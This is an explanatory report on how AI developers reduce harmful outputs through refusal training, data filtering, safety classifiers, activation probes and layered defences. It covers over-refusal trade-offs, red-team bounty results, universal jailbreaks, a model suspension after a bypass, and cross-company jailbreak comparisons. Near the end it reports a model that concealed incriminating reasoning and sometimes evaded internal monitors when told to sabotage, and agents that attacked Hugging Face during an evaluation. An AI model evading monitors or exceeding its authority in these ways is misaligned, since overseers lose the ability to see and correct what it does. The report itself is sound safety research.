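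The best results in the same study came from SInternal, a more elaborate method that first trains a model to check responses for safety, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards for safety and correct reasoning. SInternal cut the failure rate on WildJailbreak from 82% to 2.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 1.5% for Qwen3-8B, with almost no change in over-refusal. If small open models can reach such rates, the 40% to 80% failure rates after simpler training are due far more to the training than to any fixed limit of language models.

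Two results suggest the problem isn't solved. DeepSeek-R1 still failed on 39.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks after SInternal, and in longer dialogues the three models failed 17% to 34% of the time. The more closely SInternal's training data resembled the test jailbreaks, the less of the improvement can be credited to generalisation. Adding trick questions to SInternal lowered the average failure rate only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and the failure rate rose in two of the nine comparisons.

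### Why adding refusals has a cost

A developer can always make a model refuse more, but it may then refuse more harmless requests. In the invented example below, a model scores each request for danger. The lenient version refuses requests that score above 0.7, and the strict version refuses those that score above 0.4.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
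| Tools for cutting down a stop sign | Yes | 0.9 | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to steal a stop sign unseen | Yes | 0.8 | Refuses | Refuses |
| The first request, disguised | Yes | 0.5 | **Answers** | Refuses |
| How road crews remove old stop signs | No | 0.6 | Answers | **Refuses** |
| Tools for cutting down a dead tree | No | 0.45 | Answers | **Refuses** |
| What a stop sign means | No | 0.1 | Answers | Answers |

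The strict model no longer answers any harmful request, but it refuses two of the three harmless ones. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because the harmless question about road crews scores higher than the disguised harmful request. To reduce both errors, training has to change the scores by teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Training on ordinary refusal examples can make the scores worse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed. For a request about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, the trigger might be a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

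A toy model shows how such harmless wording becomes linked to refusing. Suppose the refusal probability is σ(a + b − 3), where a is the contribution from harmful intent and b is the contribution from the phrase "what tools do I need". If every refusal example contains both, the examples don't separate their effects, and training raises a and b equally, say to 3. The model then refuses 95% of harmful requests that contain the phrase, but also half of the harmless ones. If training also includes harmless questions with the phrase and normal answers, it can reach a = 6 and b = 0. The refusal rate then stays at 95% for harmful requests and drops to 5% for harmless ones.

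Xue and colleagues observed this effect in a version of Llama 3 with most refusals removed. It refused 3.6% of the harmless triggers at first and all of them after training on refusals alone. When they gave harmless examples four-fifths of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. The model refused 45.4% of much vaguer rewordings, such as one that dropped the filing cabinet and asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office, so the association had spread well beyond the exact words.

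Their remedy is to add the triggers, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions, using the same harmful requests for both and counting refusals by keywords.

| Harmless data used with the refusals | School mathematics refused | Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
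| No further training | 0.0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 248 matched examples | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |

The general-instruction recipe produces a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics, so it is far cruder than anything a commercial developer would release. The comparison still shows how much the choice of harmless examples matters, because a few hundred that closely resembled the harmful requests did more to preserve useful behaviour than 22,000 that did not. Xue and colleagues' own figures show that their method increased refusals of harmless requests on nearly every test, although they write that it reduced them.

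The wording of refusals in the training data can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety responses into the stock statement of refusal and the reasons for it. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on one part or both, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. After training on statements followed by reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a computer process. After training on the reasons alone, it answered 71%.

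Harmful compliance stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. Training on explanations that named the requested action also helped. The model then answered 80% of the harmless questions, compared with 66% after training on general explanations. This fits the earlier argument that a stock refusal has little connection to what a particular request means.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced stock refusals with explanations but found almost no difference in over-refusal. They trained their models on nine harmless examples for every harmful one, compared with Kim and Kim's four. Over-refusal was already below 10%, so there was less of it for better wording to reduce. The effect of stock refusals may therefore depend on how much harmless data accompanies them.

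*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the repetition directly. Only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in WildJailbreak's safety responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in responses to general instructions. As the share of safety data rose from zero to 40%, the share of harmless test questions that a Llama model with one billion weights refused rose from 63% to 84%. Because 63% is strangely high for a model trained with no safety data, the experiment is only weak evidence that the safety data causes these refusals, although the increase is in the same direction as in the other studies.

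### Choosing examples for coverage

For a model to refuse many kinds of harmful request without also refusing harmless ones, its developer has to choose both the harmful and the harmless training examples carefully. Li, Yu and colleagues built a set of examples called Less is Safer (LIS), with 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful.

To choose the harmful requests, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which people can often describe. One feature, for example, responds to mentions of biological weapons. For each feature j, they compared how often it was active in safety data and in general data:

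score(j) = log[p_safe / (1 − p_safe)] − log[p_general / (1 − p_general)]

A feature active in 10% of safety prompts and 1% of general prompts scores about 2.4. The researchers treated every feature with a positive score as related to safety, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Measuring per word kept long, repetitive prompts from dominating.

The choice of training prompts affects safety even when the number of prompts stays the same. After training on 1,200 prompts chosen to cover a broad range of features, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 10.0% of the SALAD-Bench jailbreaks. The rate was 19.7% with 1,200 prompts chosen at random from the same collection, and 21.8% with 1,200 chosen to cover as few features as possible.

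For the harmless requests, one model rewrote prompts to look more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them as unsafe, and another checked that they were still harmless. A third wrote responses that helped with the harmless part. The table gives Llama 3.1's average results on six measures of unsafe replies and five of over-refusal.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
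|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful requests only, chosen the same way | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless lookalikes only, written the same way | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

LIS did better than WildJailbreak on both averages with less than a hundredth of the examples. TRIDENT-Edge led to fewer than half as many unsafe replies as LIS but far more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers rank LIS first because their overall score weights the two errors about equally. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons might reasonably prefer TRIDENT-Edge.

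Training on the balanced set still led to refusals of more than a quarter of the harmless lookalikes, and the rate varied widely between tests. Llama refused 10.5% of the harmless requests in FalseReject, whose prompt-writing method the researchers had adapted, but 51.9% of those in EvoRefuse. Training on examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless evidently helps most with requests written in a similar way, so reducing over-refusal is also a generalisation problem.

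### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

All of these methods leave the model able to give the dangerous answer. Developers can instead remove documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that a model that fails to refuse has less to reveal. The earlier formula for harmful answers, h = c(1 − r), then gains a third factor:

h = c(1 − r)k

where k is the probability that the model knows enough to give useful help. Suppose that for some unfamiliar form of request, c is 0.9 and r is 0.5. If k is 0.8, the model gives dangerous help 36% of the time. If filtering cuts k to 0.1, the rate falls to 4.5%, although the model refuses no more often than before.

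In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of terms, which took little compute, and examined some of them more closely with a classifier. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By comparison, fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

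The protection was much weaker when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the models' general ability to understand biology, so they could still read and use the information. A model with a search tool could find such documents itself. Filtering therefore helps most when the dangerous information is hard to find or the user wouldn't know what to look for.

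The effect of filtering also depends on the filter and the subject. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on harmful questions by about a third. Much of the model's ability to answer those questions evidently came from documents that the filter had kept.

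Filtering works less well for cybersecurity. Rare technical details about a pathogen may appear in only a small set of specialised papers, but models learn to find flaws in programs from ordinary code, bug reports and security advice, and programmers need the same skill to fix those flaws. A filter strict enough to remove that skill would also remove much of what makes a model useful for programming, and a capable model might still work out an attack from general knowledge of how software behaves. Persuasion is difficult to filter out for the same reasons.

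Filtering is also slow to update. If a developer discovers after release that a subject is dangerous, filtering it out requires repeating pretraining, while training the model to refuse requires only another round of fine-tuning with new examples.

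## How inference-time controls work

Inference-time controls leave the model's weights unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to check whether new weights have made other answers worse, a check that is needed after another round of fine-tuning. The controls can also use information that did not exist when safety training ended, such as the answer the model is currently writing and what the same account asked last week.

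### One exchange through a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot what tools they need to cut down a stop sign. A system with all the common controls would handle the request roughly as follows, though many systems skip some steps or run several at once.

Inference-time control starts with the operator's system prompt, which comes before the user's question. The prompt might state that the users are members of the public, or that they are road crews whose employer has confirmed their identity. Safety training can't supply this fact, because the same weights serve both kinds of customer. The operator can change the rules by editing the prompt, and the change applies from the next conversation. But the main model still has to understand the request and apply the instructions to it, so a disguised request that gets past the model's trained refusals may also get past the system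 prompt.

A safety classifier then scores the question. It reads the same words as the main model, but it was trained only to separate harmful content from harmless content, so it largely avoids the competing objectives that attackers exploit in the main model. For example, an instruction about how to begin the answer is less useful to an attacker because the classifier doesn't write an answer.

If the question passes, the main model begins to answer, though its safety training may still lead it to refuse. As it responds, a probe can monitor its activations while an output classifier checks the text. The classifier can assess the answer itself, which did not exist during safety training, and a dangerous answer may be easy to recognise even when the request disguised its purpose. The classifier also keeps checking after the first few tokens, whereas Llama-2's safety training had most of its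 effect on those tokens.

When a check flags the exchange, the system can block the answer, give a safe reply such as the roads department's phone number, or transfer the conversation to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. A weaker model can still help someone whose harmless question was flagged by mistake, and it is less able to help with a dangerous one.

The developer may review the account later. One question about removing a sign means little, but 30 such questions in a week, each about a different busy junction, suggest a plan. A model that handles each conversation separately cannot detect this pattern. Account review usually happens too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it lets the developer restrict the account and improve the earlier checks.

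These controls are separate from the main model's weights, so developers can update them without retraining the model. A new classifier changes which of the model's answers reach the user, but it can't make the model worse at mathematics, as jailbreak training did with Qwen3-8B. Probes, however, depend on the main model's activations, so a developer who changes that model may need to train a new probe.

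### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments at Anthropic, training a model to refuse known attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code, so the team built separate classifiers instead.

Anthropic's researchers began with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes which content is harmful and which is harmless. Their web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The constitution also lists harmless chemistry subjects, such as cooking, household cleaners and school experiments. Without these, a classifier might learn to flag chemistry in general.

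A version of Claude trained only to be helpful then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals and used programs and other models to vary the rest by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the form of known jailbreaks. They also had a model write new attacks and added a pool of ordinary harmless material. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate examples for it and retrain the classifiers.

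The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the whole prompt. The output classifier read only the answer and estimated, after each token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Its training loss was

λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps keep the classifier from overfitting, and λ is its weight.

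During training, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the value after the third token stays at 0.8. This matches how the system works in use, since it would have stopped the answer at 0.8 and could not reverse that decision.

Stopping an answer helps only if the system does it early enough. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, Sharma and colleagues cut each answer off at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the part the user would already have read was harmful.

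### Choosing a threshold

A classifier produces a score s, and the developer chooses a threshold t. The system flags an exchange when

s ≥ t

Lowering the threshold t catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, the same trade-off as making a model's refusals stricter. In an invented example, a system screens 10 million harmless exchanges and 1,000 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.9, it catches 900 of the harmful exchanges and flags 5,000 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.6, it catches 980 and flags 100,000. The lower threshold stops 80 more harmful exchanges but interrupts 95,000 more harmless ones. That might be reasonable for preventing help with a chemical weapon, but not for preventing help with damaging stop signs.

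Even at the higher threshold, 85% of the flags in this example fall on harmless exchanges, because harmless exchanges are far more common than harmful ones. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. Safe replies and transfers to a weaker model are more useful as a result, since they do less damage than a block when the classifier is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the number of harmless requests wrongly flagged within set limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, for instance, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points.

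Without such limits, the researchers' earlier prototype, designed mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

### The same model with and without classifiers

The clearest evidence for these controls comes from a test in which only the controls changed. Sharma and colleagues sent thousands of generated jailbreaks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first without classifiers and then with input and output classifiers built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers' rules and the forbidden questions concerned chemical weapons.

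| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Compute cost | – | 23.7% higher |

The main model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the classifiers account for the difference in successful jailbreaks. Some of the attacks used methods that were not in the classifiers' training data, which is evidence that the protection extended to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a version of the model without safety training, so the 86% is not a typical failure rate.

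The estimated 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 added refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The rate of false flags also depends on how much the rules cover. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the prototype's rules on weapons of mass destruction, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic.

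In another experiment, the researchers measured what each layer contributed by testing a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against the prototype on systems with different safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The success rate was low even on the unprotected model, probably because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much safety training helps against someone who asks plainly.

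The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous requests in a domain. In this contest, the method had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours, despite rewards of up to $15,000.

To explain why universal jailbreaks matter so much, Sharma and colleagues calculated the chance of completing a process with 50 steps. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who always gets full detail then completes the process with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The best red-teamer got full detail on 60% of the questions. If this attacker got half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step would be

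0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of completing all 50 steps would be about two in a million. The researchers present this as an illustration. Real attackers could ask follow-up questions and correct some of their mistakes, and the 60% came from the prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a more usable version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, although in a live product it could have updated them after the first successful attacks.

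### Judging the whole exchange

The first system's classifiers judged the prompt and the answer separately, and further testing showed that each could look harmless when the exchange as a whole was harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything before it. Their existing input classifier could do this without special training.

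Attacks that get past separate classifiers often make the model less capable, which itself offers some protection. On difficult science questions, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

The exchange classifier required about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f, the average cost is

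c₁ + f · c₂

Their first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If c₂ is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would take.

The first stage can have a low threshold, since a wrong flag leads only to another check that the user never notices. Missing an attack is more serious because the second stage never receives that exchange. The researchers therefore set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

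### Reading the main model's activations

The final design replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, which estimates the probability of harm after each token as

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Yin and colleagues' refusal probe had the same form, with ψ as a list of the main model's activations at that token from every layer.

The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed these activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

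A probe might also partly solve the problem of safeguards that are less capable than the model they protect. If the main model decodes a disguised request that a smaller classifier cannot read, a probe may still detect the request's meaning in the main model's activations. Activations can also contain a warning that the model does not act on, as in the reasoning models that detected danger and then answered anyway.

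Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the loss at token t a weight proportional to

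exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the average of the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, before the logistic function, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Tokens with low scores have little weight, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless without a large penalty. Tokens with high scores have a large weight, so a confident false alarm is costly. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single unusual token from triggering a flag.

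On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe alone let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the larger classifier worked best, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers. The final system adds the two scores with nearly equal weight:

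z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. With c₁ close to zero, the average compute is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. However, the optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied did manipulate the activations of one small model. A probe that reads every layer may be harder to evade than one that uses a single direction, but attackers can presumably adapt to it too.

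### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by offering rewards for attacks on them, using eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a serious failure when an attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Guarded model | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
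|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 |

The newer designs had lower failure rates, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been exactly as vulnerable as the older design, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and the corresponding probability is about 4%, so the case for judging whole exchanges is stronger than the case for any one design. These calculations assume that failures occur independently, which isn't quite true when one skilled person can find several.

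The models that the classifiers guarded also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because in the earlier work the classifiers largely determined how well the whole system resisted attacks. But newer models may have better safety training, and any benefit from it would appear in the table as a benefit of the classifiers. For the last two designs, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards to favour universal attacks. The 2025 comparison is clearer evidence of what classifiers add, because it kept the guarded model the same.

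Four of the attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme achieved it against the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

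The reward programme had evidently missed failures that more skilled or better-equipped people could find. Participants in the final design's programme also found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Given what happened with the cascade, this is good evidence that such an attack takes considerable effort, but weak evidence that none exists.

Faulty software around a classifier can also let flagged text reach the user. In the 2025 contest, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole system as well as the classifiers.

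### Flag rates on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the system judged live traffic without affecting what users received. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% increase in refusals reported for the 2025 system.

This comparison exaggerates the improvement. The two figures come from different models, traffic samples, rules and thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%, both slightly less than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage over the cascade is therefore that it uses less compute, since the difference in serious failures, one compared with five, could easily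 be due to chance.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken flags is at most 0.05%. Neither figure includes refusals by the main model, which add to the over-refusal users experience.

### OpenAI's controls for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built a similar set of layers for GPT-6 Astra, mainly because the model can carry out cyberattacks. The layers combine the model's trained refusals with classifiers that run during use and later detection of abuse across accounts. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations, so two leading developers now use this technique.

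According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier systems for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent began with a fast classifier that checked only whether an exchange was about a sensitive subject, such as biology, and sent those exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage checks whether the exchange itself is harmful. A topic filter only has to recognise an attack's subject, but it also sends every harmless biology question to the second stage.

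For accounts that seem more likely to misuse Astra, OpenAI gives its monitoring more context from earlier activity and has the model refuse a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests. This combines training with an inference-time control. OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter standard, and the account's assessed risk, which can change from day to day, determines when the model applies it.

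Astra can also work as an agent, so a harmless request may lead to a dangerous action. OpenAI therefore monitors the model whenever anyone outside the company uses it with tools, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority. If they flag something in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the system may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. If they flag something in the API, the task stops.

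OpenAI expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but its announcement doesn't estimate how often. The announcement also doesn't compare attacks on Astra with and without the controls, a comparison Anthropic made for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks reflects the model's own training, so it doesn't measure how much protection the controls add.

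Inference-time controls work only where someone has switched them on. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. It has since extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra-class models with tools.

A new main model can also make an unchanged control less effective. Monitoring written reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

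## How well training and controls hold up together

Suppose a model's safety training lets through 5% of harmful attempts and a classifier running alongside the model misses 2%. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of attempts get past both. This is the main argument for defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

The calculation depends on how often the classifier misses the attempts that have already defeated the training, which may be much more often than it misses attempts in general:

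P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(classifier misses | training fails)

If 500 of 10,000 attempts defeat the training and 200 defeat the classifier, the number that get past both depends on how much those failures overlap. If the failures are independent, 10 attempts get past both. If the classifier misses 40% of the attempts that defeat the training, 200 get past both, twenty times as many. Those 200 are all the attempts the classifier misses, so it catches everything the training would have stopped, and the trained refusals add no protection. A developer who tested each layer separately would see the same 5% and 2% failure rates in both cases.

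Even a weak correlation between failures matters. If a and b are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation, the share of attempts that gets past both is

ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

With ρ = 0.1, the share rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

### Shared blind spots

Failures become correlated when some kinds of input are hard for every layer. In this invented example, the two layers fail independently within each kind of attempt.

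| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Defeats training | Defeats classifier | Defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 90% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Unfamiliar format | 10% | 41% | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| All attempts | 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.64% |

The average failure rates are still 5% and 2%. Multiplying them gives 0.1%, but more than six times that share of attempts get past both layers. An attacker who uses only the unfamiliar format succeeds 6.4% of the time.

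Developers can give several layers the same blind spots by building them from the same sources. If the same red-teamers write the examples for both refusal training and the classifier, any way of disguising a harmful request that they didn't think of will be missing from both sets. The layers can also share a blind spot if one model writes both sets of examples, or if both layers follow a policy that overlooks some danger.

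For GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept safety training on biology separate from the training of its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. OpenAI's published figures don't show how well this worked. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, and the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in a different test. At those rates, about 0.3% of attempts would get past both layers if their failures were independent, but 5.2% would if the failures overlapped as much as possible. Finding the true figure would require running both layers on the same attempts.

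Training and controls can also complement each other. For example, an output classifier may recognise a dangerous answer that the model gave because the request was disguised. If the two tend to fail on different inputs, fewer attempts get past both than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

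According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores a dangerous request at 0.9 and a borderline one at 0.6, and disguising a request lowers its score by 0.25. If the classifier blocks scores above 0.7, the disguised dangerous request gets through. If it blocks scores above 0.4, only the disguised borderline request does.

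Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

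Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Late in June, it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure covers one technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about other techniques. Outside controls have a clearer advantage in how quickly they can be fixed, since Anthropic could change what every Fable user received within weeks.

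### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, not to the abilities that made Mythos unusual. It also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

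If weaker models can do the same work, an attacker gains little from getting Fable to do it. But Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and had a commercial interest in a low rating. The comparison also covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out that someone could extend the technique to harder targets. Anthropic says, however, that all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by then were minor.

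The government also had reason to be cautious, because a reported bypass of a model with exceptional offensive abilities could be an early sign of a broader failure, and waiting to find out could be harmful. But suspending the model also took it away from people using it to find and fix flaws.

Outside researchers often have similar disagreements with developers. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release.

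### The same attacks on four companies' models

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against models from four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions with inherently dangerous content, and half were plainly malicious. Running every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so they tested in three rounds. In each domain, a combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 others, and finally at least 75% of all 72. They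 called a combination a universal jailbreak if it passed the final round in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert combinations (of 500) | Total universal jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
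| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that attacking Grok can cost as little as $24 in the cyber domain. These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

An expert who combined techniques based on experience did much better than a random search. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both succeeded most often in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

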